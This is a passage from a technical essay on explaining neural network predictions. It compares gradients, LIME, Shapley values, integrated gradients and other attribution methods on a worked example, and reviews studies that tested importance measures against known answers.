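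That caution also applies to *Neural networks for estimation of facial palsy after vestibular schwannoma surgery*, which repeated the training 1,000 times and compared the results with 1,000 values from shuffled data. More runs can make even a tiny difference statistically significant without adding any patients.

The EEG model also had a gate, a set of learned weights that scale the features and that many researchers would interpret as measures of importance. The gate's ranking of the features was consistent across training starts. But the feature whose removal did the most harm ranked last, and across all the features the ranking was negatively correlated with the results of retraining.

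## Explaining a single classification

A ranking of features that is right for a network as a whole can be wrong for one person. In the example network, x1 has no effect when x2 is −3. If a patient has that x2 value, a doctor would be wrong to attribute the patient's result to x1 just because x1 matters for most patients.

The direction of an effect can also differ between cases. Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, trained a classifier to separate *Iris versicolor* from two other species of iris. Petal size was the main reason for classifying flowers of both other species as not *versicolor*, but *Iris setosa* has smaller petals than *versicolor* and *Iris virginica* has larger ones. A ranking of features over the whole dataset would put petal size first without showing the direction of its effect, and the two opposite effects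 could cancel out in a signed average.

Researchers have four main ways to measure how features influence the classification of a single case. They can compute the slope of the output at that case, replace a feature's value and see how the output changes, fit a simple model to the network's outputs near that case, or divide the prediction among the features. The case x1 = 0, x2 = 0 of the example network illustrates each method.

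### The gradient

For a classifier with two classes, Baehrens and colleagues define the explanation of a case as the gradient of the probability, which is the list of its slopes with respect to each feature:

gradient for feature i = ∂p/∂x_i, computed at the case.

A positive gradient means that slightly increasing the feature would raise the probability, and a larger value means a faster rise. At (0, 0), the gradient is 0 for x1 and 0.04 for x2.

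Statisticians had already used the same slopes on the log-odds scale. Orna and Nathan Intrator called them generalised weights in the 1990s:

generalised weight of feature i = ∂ ln(p/(1 − p)) / ∂x_i.

This is the slope formula from the first section, and it gives 0 for x1 and 0.54 for x2. Multiplying a generalised weight by p(1 − p) gives the gradient of the probability, so both rank the features of a case identically. But the gradient of the probability is small for every feature when p is close to 0 or 1, which makes it awkward to compare across patients.

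An R function by Fritsch and Guenther plots the generalised weights of all cases against a feature. In *Neural networks*, Zhang tells clinical readers that weights near zero for all cases suggest no effect, while a large variance suggests a non-linear one. The spread of the weights for x1 in the example network is informative, though their average would be misleading. In *Robust Interpretation of Neural Network Models*, Intrator and Intrator (1997) tested their approach on data simulated from known models. They concluded that it worked well and could reveal interactions, but that one can still misinterpret a network, especially if its approximation to the true model is not very robust.

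An analyst without the weights can estimate a slope by changing an input slightly. *Neural Nets Tell Why*, a 1991 magazine article, describes running the network once with a small amount added to one input and once with the same amount subtracted, then dividing the difference between the two outputs by the total change in the input. For x2, adding and subtracting 0.1 gives log-odds of 2.483 and 2.374, so the estimated slope is 0.54.

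Some classifiers return only a class label, which has no gradient. The iris classifier, for example, assigned each flower to a class by a vote of its four nearest neighbours. Baehrens and colleagues therefore fitted a smooth model to the classifier's predictions and used that model's gradient. They could run the classifier to label as many extra points as they wanted, although an accurate approximation is harder to fit when there are many features.

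The gradient describes only very small changes, so a larger change in x1 could still have an effect even though the gradient for x1 is zero.

### Removing or replacing a feature

A different approach is to ask how the prediction would change if the value of a feature were unknown. Few classifiers accept an unknown value, and retraining without the feature is expensive. Marko Robnik-Šikonja and Igor Kononenko proposed in 2008 to simulate the missing value by averaging. In Robnik-Šikonja (2018), *Explanation of Prediction Models with ExplainPrediction*, the method has the name EXPLAIN:

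prediction difference for feature i = p(x) − Σ_a P(x_i = a) · p(x with x_i replaced by a).

Here a runs over the feature's possible values, and P(x_i = a) is how common each value is. For a continuous feature, EXPLAIN divides the range into intervals and uses their midpoints.

Suppose the values −5, 0 and 5 are equally common for x1 in the data, and −3, 0 and 3 for x2. With x2 at 0, the three values of x1 give probabilities of 0.05, 0.92 and 0.05, which average 0.34. The prediction difference for x1 is therefore 0.92 − 0.34 = 0.58. With x1 at 0, the three values of x2 give 0.05, 0.92 and 0.95, which average 0.64, so the difference for x2 is 0.92 − 0.64 = 0.28. By this measure x1 ranks above x2, even though the gradient for x1 is zero.

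In *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017) use a log-odds version called the weight of evidence. It is the base-2 logarithm of the odds with the feature minus the base-2 logarithm of the odds without it, which is 4.5 for x1 and 2.7 for x2.

Averaging over all values of a feature ignores how it depends on the other features, so it creates the same kind of unrealistic inputs that affect partial dependence plots. Zintgraf and colleagues, who worked with images, instead drew replacement values that fitted the surrounding pixels. A pixel then counts as important only if it matters for the class and its neighbours do not predict its value. This avoids unrealistic inputs, but a feature the network relies on heavily can score close to zero because another feature predicts it.

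They also replaced whole patches of an image, because they expected the loss of one pixel to have little effect on a network. To their surprise, replacing single pixels had a measurable effect, but the resulting pictures were hard to interpret. Explaining one image took 20 to 70 minutes, depending on the network.

Replacing one feature at a time fails when features can substitute for each other. Suppose a classifier reports a disease if a patient has either of two symptoms, and this patient has both. Removing either symptom alone leaves the diagnosis unchanged, so both score zero, although together they are the whole reason for it.

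The scores can also add up to too much. Robnik-Šikonja gives an example with three yes/no features, where the class depends on whether the number of yeses is odd or even. If any one feature is missing, even a perfect model can only guess. EXPLAIN therefore gives each feature a score of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, for a total of 1.5, while the prediction is only 0.5 higher than a guess.

### A linear model around the case

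Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) in 2016. It replaces the network, near one case, with a model that people can read:

1. Generate many altered copies of the case.
2. Run them through the network and record the outputs.
3. Give each copy a weight, which is larger the closer the copy is to the case.
4. Fit a simple model, such as a short linear regression, to the weighted outputs, and report its coefficients.

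For two features and a linear model, LIME looks for the numbers b0, b1 and b2 that minimise

Σ_k π_k · (f(x_k) − b0 − b1·x1_k − b2·x2_k)²,

where x_k is the k-th copy, with features x1_k and x2_k, and π_k is its weight. Software usually adds a penalty that keeps the number or size of the coefficients down.

The result depends on how far the copies spread. In the example network, suppose we take the nine points that combine x1 = −s, 0 and s with x2 = −s, 0 and s, weight them equally, and fit the log-odds. The coefficient for x2 is 0.67 when s = 3 and 1.00 when s = 1, and it approaches the gradient, 0.54, as s shrinks towards zero. The coefficient for x1 is always 0, because the hump is symmetrical about x1 = 0.

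With s = 3, the linear model reproduces only half of the variation in the network's log-odds over the nine points, so an analyst can tell that the fit is missing something. It therefore makes sense to report the local model's coefficients together with how well it fits.

Oh (2025), in *A method for explaining individual predictions in neural networks*, lists the choice of weights as one of LIME's main drawbacks, because it takes some expertise and directly affects the explanation. Another is instability, since small changes to the input can noticeably change the explanation. Because the copies are random, two runs on the same case can also give different explanations.

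### Shapley values

In the 1950s Lloyd Shapley worked out a way to divide the proceeds of a joint project among its participants. To apply his method to a prediction, one treats the features as the participants and the change in output as the proceeds. The result is an attribution, a set of numbers that divides one prediction among its features.

The division needs a baseline, a reference input (or dataset) with which to compare the case. Let v(S) be the model's output when the features in the set S have the case's values and all others have the baseline's. The Shapley value of feature i is

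φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S and i) − v(S) ],

where n is the number of features, |S| is the number of features in S, and the sum runs over all sets S that leave out i. In words, one changes the features from the baseline's values to the case's, one after another, and notes how much each change adds to the output. The Shapley value is a feature's average addition over all possible orders.

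For the case (0, 0) and the baseline (5, −2), the calculation uses four log-odds:

| x1 | x2 | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (baseline) | −2 (baseline) | −3.00 |
| 0 (case) | −2 (baseline) | −0.23 |
| 5 (baseline) | 0 (case) | −2.99 |
| 0 (case) | 0 (case) | 2.43 |

If x1 changes first, it adds 2.77, and x2 then adds 2.66. If x2 changes first, it adds almost nothing (0.005), and x1 then adds 5.43. The averages are

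φ_1 = (2.77 + 5.43)/2 = 4.10

φ_2 = (0.005 + 2.66)/2 = 1.33

These add up to 5.43, the difference between the case's log-odds and the baseline's. Shapley values always add up in this way.

They also handle the examples on which EXPLAIN fails. When a patient with both symptoms is compared with one who has neither, each symptom gets half of the credit for the diagnosis. In the odd-or-even example, each of the three features gets 1/6, for a total of 0.5, the amount by which the prediction exceeds a guess.

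Erik Štrumbelj and Kononenko's method, IME, uses Shapley values, with v(S) as the expected prediction given the features in S. The number of sets doubles with each feature, so the 19 features of the cancer networks would require 524,288 sets. Robnik-Šikonja explains that the link to Shapley's theory lets IME estimate the values from a random sample instead. SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published in 2017, is a widely used family of methods for the same purpose. One of them, KernelSHAP, estimates Shapley values with a weighted linear regression similar to LIME's, but uses inputs with some features switched to baseline values.

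Integrated gradients, by Mukund Sundararajan and co-workers, divide the same total differently. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline b to the case x and adds up the slopes along the way:

IG_i = (x_i − b_i) · ∫ from 0 to 1 of ∂f/∂x_i (b + t·(x − b)) dt.

In the example, this gives 4.41 for x1 and 1.02 for x2. The total is again 5.43, but the split differs because gradually changing both features together gives the network different intermediate inputs than changing one and then the other.

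### What the numbers compare

The methods give the following results for the same case and the same network:

| Method | Alternative to the case | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient of the log-odds | Very slightly different values | 0 | 0.54 |
| Local linear fit, s = 1 | Values up to 1 unit away | 0 | 1.00 |
| Prediction difference (probability) | Typical values of one feature | 0.58 | 0.28 |
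| Shapley values (log-odds) | x1 = 5 and x2 = −2 | 4.10 | 1.33 |
| Integrated gradients (log-odds) | x1 = 5 and x2 = −2 | 4.41 | 1.02 |

The rows do not contradict one another. The gradient and the local fit are rates of change per unit of the feature, so they suit someone who wants to know what a small change would do. The other three compare the case with something further away, so they suit a patient who wants to know why her risk is higher than a typical person's or a particular other person's. She would learn that x1 is the main reason, even though changing it slightly would not lower her risk.

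### The choice of baseline

Shapley values for one case can change completely with the baseline. For the case at (0, 0):

| Baseline (x1, x2) | Shapley value of x1 | Shapley value of x2 |
|---|---|---|
| (5, −2) | 4.10 | 1.33 |
| (5, 0) | 5.43 | 0 |
| (0, −3) | 0 | 5.43 |
| (5, −6) | 0 | 5.44 |

A feature that has the same value in the case and the baseline always gets zero, which accounts for the zeros in the second and third rows. In the last row, x1 gets zero even though it affects the log-odds. Changing x1 from 5 to 0 lowers them by 5.43 when x2 is −6 and raises them by 5.43 when x2 is 0, and these two effects average to zero.

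SHAP usually takes a whole dataset as the baseline. *On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) uses the fact that the resulting values are averages of those for single reference inputs. If the dataset consisted of (5, −2) and (5, −6), x1 would get 2.05 and x2 would get 3.38, reversing the ranking for (5, −2) alone.

When features are correlated, their scores also depend on how one fills in missing features. Suppose a model's output is simply x1, and x2 always equals x1 in the data. Both are 1 for our case and 0 on average. Random filling draws missing values at random from the dataset, which gives x1 a score of 1 and x2 a score of 0. Conditional filling uses values that fit the known features, so knowing x2 reveals x1, and each gets 0.5. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) summarizes the objections that random filling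 ignores the dependence between features and can produce inconsistent inputs, and that conditional filling fails to separate correlated features to which the model responds differently. Random filling seems better for studying what the model does with its inputs, since the model in this example never uses x2.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that attributions should depend on the baseline, and that this dependence is a fault only if researchers leave the baseline unstated or present their attribution as the only valid one. By the same reasoning, someone who reports "the Shapley value" of a feature without saying how they filled in the missing features has not fully specified the quantity. This seems right, but stating the baseline doesn't help a user who has no reason to prefer one baseline to another.

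*Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) raises a more fundamental objection, that with a single baseline input, the values don't reflect how the model behaves on most inputs. The calculation above used the network's outputs for only four inputs, so its outputs for all others could change without affecting the result. This is a fault if a user wants to know which features determine the class, but not if they want to compare two particular inputs.

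Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, start from that second aim. They consider a feature irrelevant to a prediction if its value belongs to no minimal set of feature values that guarantees the prediction. They prove that, for any number of yes/no features, there are functions whose Shapley values are misleading about which features are relevant.

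A small classifier shows how this can happen. Let x1 and x2 be 0 or 1, with all four combinations equally common. The classifier returns 0.2 whenever x1 = 1, returns 0 for (0, 1), and returns 0.8 for (0, 0). For the case (1, 1), the value of x1 alone guarantees the output of 0.2. But its Shapley value is

½ · [(0.2 − 0.3) + (0.2 − 0.1)] = 0,

where 0.3 is the average output and 0.1 is the average when x2 = 1. The Shapley value of x2, which makes no difference once x1 is 1, is −0.1.

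In their defence, Shapley values are meant to explain why the output is 0.1 below average, and learning that x2 = 1 does lower the expected output. But a user who read them as a ranking of what determined the prediction would get the order backwards. Such examples have been criticized as artificial because they treat class labels as numbers. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024) reply in *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* by showing that there are arbitrarily many examples among classifiers with yes/no features. None of this establishes how often the problem arises in trained networks. A later version of *Towards trustable SHAP scores* keeps Shapley's formula but changes v(S), and concludes that the corrected scores are safe to use.

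### How often the methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the results disagreed. The data scientists counted it as a disagreement if the methods gave different top features, ordered them differently or gave them opposite signs, but not if only the numbers differed, because the methods use different scales.

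Krishna and colleagues based six measures of agreement on these complaints and used them to compare six methods: LIME, KernelSHAP, the gradient, SmoothGrad (the average gradient over slightly altered copies of the case), gradient times input (each feature's gradient multiplied by its value) and integrated gradients. One of their datasets had seven features for each of 4,937 criminal defendants and a label of high or low risk of reoffending.

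For a neural network trained on these data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for some defendants. The gradient generally agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input with integrated gradients, but the first two methods disagreed strongly with the last two.

Much of the disagreement between these methods follows from their definitions. For the linear model z = 2·x1 + x2, with x1 = 0.1 and x2 = 3, the gradient ranks x1 first, by 2 to 1, while gradient times input ranks x2 first, by 3 to 0.2. Both results are exactly right about the model, so their disagreement doesn't show that either method has failed.

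Disagreement was at least as strong for the neural network as for logistic regression, and it was stronger for the data on loan applicants, which had 20 features. It was severe for a network that sorted news articles by topic, where most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words. For an image classifier, LIME and KernelSHAP agreed well on segments of the picture (rank correlation 0.90), but integrated gradients and SmoothGrad showed almost no agreement on single pixels (correlation 0.001).

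Some of the higher agreement scores are less reassuring than they look. For the defendants, the researchers compared each method's top five features out of seven. Any two such lists share at least three features, and lists chosen at random share 3.6 on average.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training networks so that the methods agree, with the developer choosing how much agreement to require. This changes the model rather than explaining the original one. Laberge (2024) gives a theoretical reason to value agreement. When all methods agree, their explanations match that of an additive model. Agreement may therefore indicate that interactions between features have little effect on the classification. It can't show that the model is right, and two methods with nearly the same definition will agree anyway.

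### Can an attribution predict the effect of a change?

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, examine a common use of attributions, which is to infer how the output would respond if a feature changed somewhat. A rejected loan applicant might want to know whether a higher value would help, and a radiologist whether the output is sensitive to a watermark on the X-ray. Their main theorem has four premises:

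- The method is complete, meaning that the attributions add up to the case's output minus the average output over the baseline.
- The method is linear in a particular sense. If the model is a sum of one curve per feature, each feature gets what it would get if its own curve were the whole model.
- The feature is continuous, and the baseline includes values of it outside the neighbourhood of the case that the user is asking about.
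- The class of models is rich. For any behaviour near the case that the user wants to detect, it contains models that behave that way there and continue in straight pieces elsewhere.

SHAP and integrated gradients satisfy the first two premises, and neural networks of reasonable size satisfy the last. The theorem concerns any rule that uses only the attribution to decide between two kinds of behaviour, such as rising and falling. Such a rule has a certain chance of recognising each kind, and the two chances can't be guaranteed to add up to more than 1, which is the total for a coin toss.

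Suppose a network has one feature, which is 0 at the baseline and 1 in the case being explained, and the network's output is also 0 at the baseline and 1 in the case. Completeness then requires the attribution to be 1. One network's output might rise in a straight line from 0 to 1, while another's might rise to 2 at the halfway point and then fall back to 1. Both networks give the feature the same attribution, but increasing it beyond 1 raises the first network's output and lowers the second's. More generally, one can keep a model fixed near the case and change it far away to give the attribution any value.

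This worst-case result rules out a guarantee that a rule works for every model in the class, but a rule could still work for most networks that people train. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore add a result about averages. For a simple family of curves, a·xⁿ − x with a drawn from a normal distribution, the attribution has the wrong sign between a quarter and half of the time.

They also ran experiments on five datasets of ordinary features and three of images, with ten networks for each. For 20 test cases per network, they varied one feature at a time by up to a tenth of its range and recorded the output. They then used the attributions to predict whether increasing the feature raised the output more than decreasing it did, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were about as accurate as guessing in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad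 and LIME did much better on some of the ordinary datasets, but no method did well on images.

The first of these tests was stricter on SHAP than necessary because its rule used only the sign and size of the attribution. In a linear model with coefficient b, a feature's SHAP value is b times the difference between the case's value and the average. When b is positive, the SHAP value is negative for any case below the average, even though increasing the feature would raise the output. Dividing the SHAP value by that difference would recover b. So some of the failure comes from how the attribution is interpreted, although the researchers chose their rule because people interpret attributions this way in published applications. In a model with strong curvature or interactions, dividing would not help, and the theorem applies in full.

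The theorem doesn't apply to the gradient, because the gradient doesn't depend on a baseline. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient can always be used to detect whether the output is sensitive to a feature, if the change in the feature is small enough. For larger changes, they recommend running the model on many altered inputs. If the output can't change faster than a known limit, about 20,000 runs are enough to test whether a 5% change in any of ten features can move the output by more than 1%. This test would detect more than 90% of such effects without a false alarm. For one or two features, an effect curve drawn through the case can answer the same question with a few dozen runs.

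Shapley values can still be used to divide the difference between the network's output for a case and its output for a stated baseline, which is all that completeness guarantees. But a value near zero may not mean that a feature has no effect, as one study of clinical trials inferred when judging which eligibility criteria mattered.

### Following the contributions through the network

The methods so far treat the network as a black box or need only its slopes. Oh returns to the weights, with a method called NNexplainer that follows each feature's contribution from layer to layer. For every hidden unit, one computes the weighted sum u_j that it receives for the case and divides its output h_j by this sum. Oh calls the ratio the transformation rate. With one hidden layer, the contribution of feature i is

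C_i = Σ_j x_i · w_ij · (h_j/u_j) · v_j.

This is Olden's connection-weight score with two extra factors, the feature's value and the transformation rate. They make the result specific to the case and exclude the contributions of hidden units that are switched off. In deeper networks, one repeats the multiplication for each layer. For classifiers, Oh leaves out the last step, which turns class scores into probabilities, so each feature's contribution for or against a class is measured on the scale of the scores.

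Oh demonstrates the method on a network that predicts house prices in Boston. For one house, the contributions add up to the predicted price of 29.06 thousand dollars. The number of rooms contributes 71.67, and most other features lower the prediction. The share of residents of low social status contributes −8.56, whereas SHAP gives the same feature +2.14 for the same house.

Different baselines probably explain the opposite signs. SHAP compares the house with the average prediction of 23.18, and 7.53% is presumably a low share for the area. NNexplainer implicitly compares it with an input of all zeros. Since Oh rescaled the features to run from 0 to 1, that input represents a house with the lowest value of every feature, including the number of rooms. This strange reference would explain why one feature can contribute more than twice the price.

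Oh points out that the method is fast and always gives the same answer for the same network. The hidden units in the example network multiply their weighted sum by one constant if it is positive and by another if it is negative. For such units, the transformation rate is the slope, so the method gives the same numbers as gradient times input, which is just as fast and repeatable.

The published algorithm also has no step for biases. In our example network, both features are 0 for the case at (0, 0), so both contributions are 0 and the log-odds of 2.43 remain unexplained. With logistic hidden units, h_j is 0.5 when u_j is 0, so the ratio also becomes very large for weighted sums close to zero.

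### Guarantees over a region

Another option is to describe a region of inputs in which the classification is certain to stay the same, rather than score features. Adam and Likas (2023), in *A Set Membership Approach to Discovering Feature Relevance*, do this with intervals, which form boxes in the space of inputs. A box gives each feature its own range, so it can't express a condition such as "the older the patient, the lower the cholesterol must be".

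Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues (2025), in *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification*, allow conditions that combine features. They define a space explanation of a class as a logical formula such that the network assigns every input satisfying the formula to that class. For the example network, one can prove the following by hand:

if x2 ≥ 2·|x1| − 1.9, then p ≥ 0.5.

The case at (0, 0) satisfies the condition, and so do infinitely many others. The formula shows that a patient with a higher x2 can have an x1 further from zero without changing class, which none of the scores above shows. The condition is sufficient but not necessary for this classification, since the input (1, 0) fails it but still has a probability of 0.79.

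For real networks, Labbaf and colleagues translate the network into logical constraints, then add the case's feature values and the claim that the network assigns some other class. A program called a solver proves that these statements contradict each other. They then use Craig interpolation to extract from the proof a more general condition on the features that still produces the contradiction, so the network assigns the same class to any input that meets this condition.

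They tried this on a network with 13 features and 50 hidden units that classifies people by their risk of a heart attack. An explanation took 0.04 seconds on average but typically consisted of 51 inequalities, which few patients or doctors would want to read. Simplifying one version as far as possible left fewer than four inequalities on average and took about 17 seconds. For a network with 784 inputs that recognises handwritten digits, the explanations took about 10 seconds each, and the full simplification of 50 of them didn't finish within two hours. The time rose steeply as the researchers added hidden layers.

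## Checking the measures against known answers

A space explanation comes with a proof that it is correct about the network. Scores and curves usually come without one, so researchers test them on problems where they already know the answer. "The answer" can mean either how the data arose or what the trained network does with its inputs.

### When the network and the process differ

Maier, Humphrey and colleagues (2016), in *Improved Validation Framework and R-Package for Artificial Neural Network Models*, trained networks to predict how cloudy water would be after treatment. The features were the cloudiness, pH, colour and ultraviolet absorbance of the raw water, and the dose of alum, a chemical that removes the cloudiness. Cloudier raw water should lead to cloudier treated water, and more alum to clearer water. Three of the networks predicted new samples about equally well:

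| Hidden units | Weights | Typical error | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 99 | 0.29 | 0.81 |
| 12 | 85 | 0.31 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 8 | 0.32 | 0.78 |

Lek's profiles for the three networks looked very different. In the network with 14 hidden units, the predicted cloudiness fell as the raw water became cloudier and rose with the dose of alum. The network with 12 hidden units had more complicated curves than one would expect from the chemistry. Both this network and the one with 14 predicted negative cloudiness for some inputs. Only the network with one hidden unit behaved plausibly, although Maier and colleagues suspect it was too simple.

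The profiles of the largest network accurately described the network, but the relationship they showed does not hold for real water. A method that reported "more alum, clearer water" for that network would have agreed with the chemistry but misdescribed the model. Engineers who want to learn about water treatment need results that are correct about the chemistry, which no method can get from this network. Engineers who are deciding whether to use the network need an accurate description of it so they can find the mistake.

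Most tests with artificial data don't separate a method's errors from the network's. The researcher generates data from an invented formula, trains a network on it, and checks whether a method recovers the formula's ranking of the features. If it doesn't, the method may have measured the features' influence wrongly, or the network may have learned something other than the formula. Kingston and colleagues used their artificial time series partly to study the second possibility. They trained networks with backpropagation, which improves the weights step by step from one starting point, and with an algorithm that searches much more widely for good weights. They found that the influence measures were a better indicator than prediction error of whether a network had learned the right relationship.

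### The exchange in *Ecological Modelling*

*Review and comparison of methods to study the contribution of variables* (Gevrey, Dimopoulos and Lek, 2003) compared seven methods on field data. Its networks used habitat features to predict the density of brown trout spawning nests in a stretch of river.

| Method | What the analyst does | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Partial derivatives | Computes the output's slope for each feature | Most useful, with the most complete results |
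| Profile | Varies one feature while holding the others at fixed values | Second, because it shows the shape of the effect |
| Perturb | Adds a disturbance to one feature | Good ranking, but unstable |
| Weights | Computes the Garson score | Good ranking, but unstable |
| Improved stepwise a | Removes a feature and its weights from the trained network | Differences between features too faint |
| Improved stepwise b | Fixes a feature at its mean in the trained network | Same results as stepwise a |
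| Classical stepwise | Adds or removes features and compares the errors | Poorest |

Nobody knew how much each feature mattered to the trout, so these verdicts concern how informative and stable the results were, not whether they were correct.

Olden and colleagues made this objection in the same journal a year later. They used Monte Carlo simulation to generate many random datasets with numerical relationships they had set themselves. They therefore knew the correct ranking of the features, and they scored each method by how closely its ranking matched the correct one.

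The connection-weight score had an average similarity of 0.92. The other methods scored between 0.28 and 0.74, and Garson's method did worst, although ecologists used it most. Only the connection-weight score consistently ranked all the features correctly. The others identified either the few most important features or none at all.

Testing the measures against known answers was a clear improvement on testing them with trout data, and many ecologists adopted the connection-weight score after it came first in the simulation. But in the example network, which has two hidden units, the score is zero for x1 even though x1 has a large effect. The kind of data and the definition of the correct ranking probably explain the difference.

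### Choosing the true ranking

Suppose that five features, all standardised, have correlations with a standardised outcome of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0, and that every pair of features has a correlation of 0.2. A linear regression on a very large sample gives these coefficients:

| Feature | Correlation with the outcome | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0.8 | 0.72 |
| x2 | 0.6 | 0.47 |
| x3 | 0.4 | 0.22 |
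| x4 | 0.2 | −0.03 |
| x5 | 0 | −0.28 |

The last feature is correlated with the other four, which together push the outcome up, so its correlation with the outcome can be zero only if its coefficient is negative.

Input x5 comes last if we define the true ranking by correlation, but third, ahead of x3 and x4, if we define it by the size of the coefficients. This choice affects how the two weight-based scores are judged. In a linear network the connection-weight scores are these coefficients, and ranking them from highest to lowest with their signs reproduces the correlation ranking exactly. An unsigned score can at best reproduce the ranking by size, so placing x5 third would count as an error in a test against the correlations, even though a change in x5 moves this model's output more than the same change in x3.

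Even a well-understood process may not have a single true ranking of its inputs. In the water data, the cloudiness of the raw water alone accounts for about 19% of the variance in the outcome and the alum dose alone for about 7%, but together they account for about 76%. Maier and colleagues therefore found it difficult to say which order of importance was correct, even though they knew what the chemistry should look like.

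Groemping (2015) reviewed importance measures for regression models and concluded that none has a convincing theoretical basis, though she considered some useful for a rough assessment when there is no good theory of the subject. A simulation does not solve this problem, because its designer must pick one definition of importance and treat the others as errors.

### Linear data and signed sums

The connection-weight score is nearly exact when small weights keep the hidden units close to linear. Maier and colleagues point out that such weights are enough to fit a linear relationship, but fitting a non-linear one requires the curved parts of the logistic function. A simulation with mainly linear relationships therefore tests the score under the conditions that suit it best.

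In Olden's method, paths with opposite signs cancel, which the documentation of NeuralNetTools' *olden* function describes as an advantage over Garson's method. This is right for two nearly identical hidden units but wrong for the example network, where the paths cancel only in the score.

Fischer (2015), in *How to determine the unique contributions of input-variables*, argued that most systematic comparisons had the same methodological faults, and ran a simulation designed to avoid them. The methods had to estimate each feature's contribution to the non-linear function that the network computes. Garson's method did better than the connection-weight score in every sample, the opposite of the 2004 result.

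The two results are compatible if the simulations differed in the relationships they contained or in their definition of the right answer. Neither result justifies preferring one measure in general, because someone with a new dataset doesn't know which simulation it resembles. An analyst who knew the relationships were linear would have little reason to train a network.

It also isn't always clear which formula a comparison tested. Maier and colleagues print a version of the Garson score that multiplies each hidden unit's shares by the size of its output weight, which the version defined earlier does not do. For the example network, both versions give 67% and 33%. With the extra hidden unit whose output weight is 0.001, the score for x1 drops to 44% in the version defined earlier but stays at 67% in theirs. If one study finds Garson's method poor and another finds it good, they may have tested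 different calculations.

Greer Kingston and co-workers tried to repair the connection-weight score by passing each input weight through the hidden unit's own curve, g, before multiplying:

modified score of feature i = Σ_j g(w_ij)·v_j.

This limits the influence of very large weights, and Maier and colleagues report that it improved the results in some situations. The choice of curve matters because the logistic function turns a weight of 0 into 0.5. In a network with z = 6·h1 − 3, a feature with no connection would therefore score 0.5 × 6 = 3. The hyperbolic tangent, a similar curve that runs from −1 to 1, avoids this because it turns 0 into 0. With either curve, x1 still scores zero in the example network, since its two input weights are equal and the output weights are opposite.

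### Later comparisons

Kemp and colleagues' randomisation of inputs did at least as well as the connection-weight score. *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure* (2018) also uses a black-box method, but measures a feature's importance by how much its partial dependence curve varies. For a continuous feature, this is the standard deviation of the curve's heights, so a flat curve gives zero.

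A demonstration of the method used 500 cases from a standard artificial benchmark devised by Friedman:

Y = 10·sin(π·x1·x2) + 20·(x3 − 0.5)² + 10·x4 + 5·x5 + noise.

The data have ten independent features, each distributed uniformly between 0 and 1, and only the first five have an effect. A network with eight hidden units learned the data. Garson's method ranked the irrelevant x8 above x5, and the connection-weight score ranked the irrelevant x10 above x2. The measure based on partial dependence ranked the first five features above the rest.

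Applied to the true formula, that measure gives about 2.9 for x4, 2.2 for each of x1 and x2, 1.5 for x3 and 1.4 for x5. The mistake about x2 is therefore serious, since only x4 has a larger effect. We know less about how often such mistakes happen, because the demonstration involved a single network. The benchmark also favours partial dependence. Its features are independent, and although its one interaction can reverse the effects of x1 and x2 when both are high, the rises and falls do not come close to cancelling in the average curves. In Goldstein and colleagues' simulation, where the slopes of −5 and +5 averaged to zero, the same measure would have given X2 an importance close to zero.

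de Oña and Garrido (2014), in *Extracting the contribution of independent variables in neural network models*, looked at how far the results depend on the starting weights. Their data came from 858 interviews with bus passengers in Granada, who scored 12 aspects of the service from 0 to 10. They trained 50 networks with each number of hidden units from 1 to 30, which makes 1,500 networks. Six hidden units gave the lowest average error, so they applied four methods to the 50 networks of that size: perturb, profile, connection weights and partial derivatives.

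These 50 networks had the same layout and training procedure, but their rankings varied widely. The profile method was among the steadier ones. It always gave bus frequency a relative importance above 70% and cleanliness one below 50%. With partial derivatives, which Gevrey and colleagues had judged the most useful method, the importance of any of the 12 aspects could fall anywhere between 0% and 100%, depending on the network. When de Oña and Garrido averaged each method's results over all 50 networks, the four rankings became similar and agreed with those that other techniques had produced from the same survey. The averaged profile method ranked frequency first and cleanliness last.

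The variation doesn't prove that the methods were inaccurate, because a faithful method should rank fare and speed differently if one network relies on the fare and another on speed. The averages describe what networks of this kind tend to learn from the survey, which is what a bus company wants to know, but they may not describe any of the 50 networks. Averaging also wouldn't remove an error that a method makes in every network. The average connection-weight score of x1, for instance, would stay close to zero across the example network and any number of copies with slightly different weights.

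Maier and colleagues reviewed six comparisons, including one that Xingli Giam and Olden published in 2015, and found no method that was consistently accurate. They suspected that the choice of data had biased some results towards particular methods. They recommended calculating five measures: the Garson score, the connection-weight score, the modified score, Lek's profile and partial derivatives. For partial derivatives, they took the square root of the average squared slope, so that positive and negative slopes don't cancel. In the example network, for three cases with x1 = −1, 0 and 1 and x2 = 0, this gives 1.86 for x1 and 1.04 for x2, or 64% and 36% of the total.

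### Deleting features from a trained network

Testing whether a ranking is faithful to the network does not require knowing how the data arose. The analyst removes the features that a method ranks highest and measures how much the network's output or accuracy changes. If it changes little, the ranking was wrong about this network. The two improved stepwise methods in the trout study were early versions of this idea, used to produce a ranking rather than check one.

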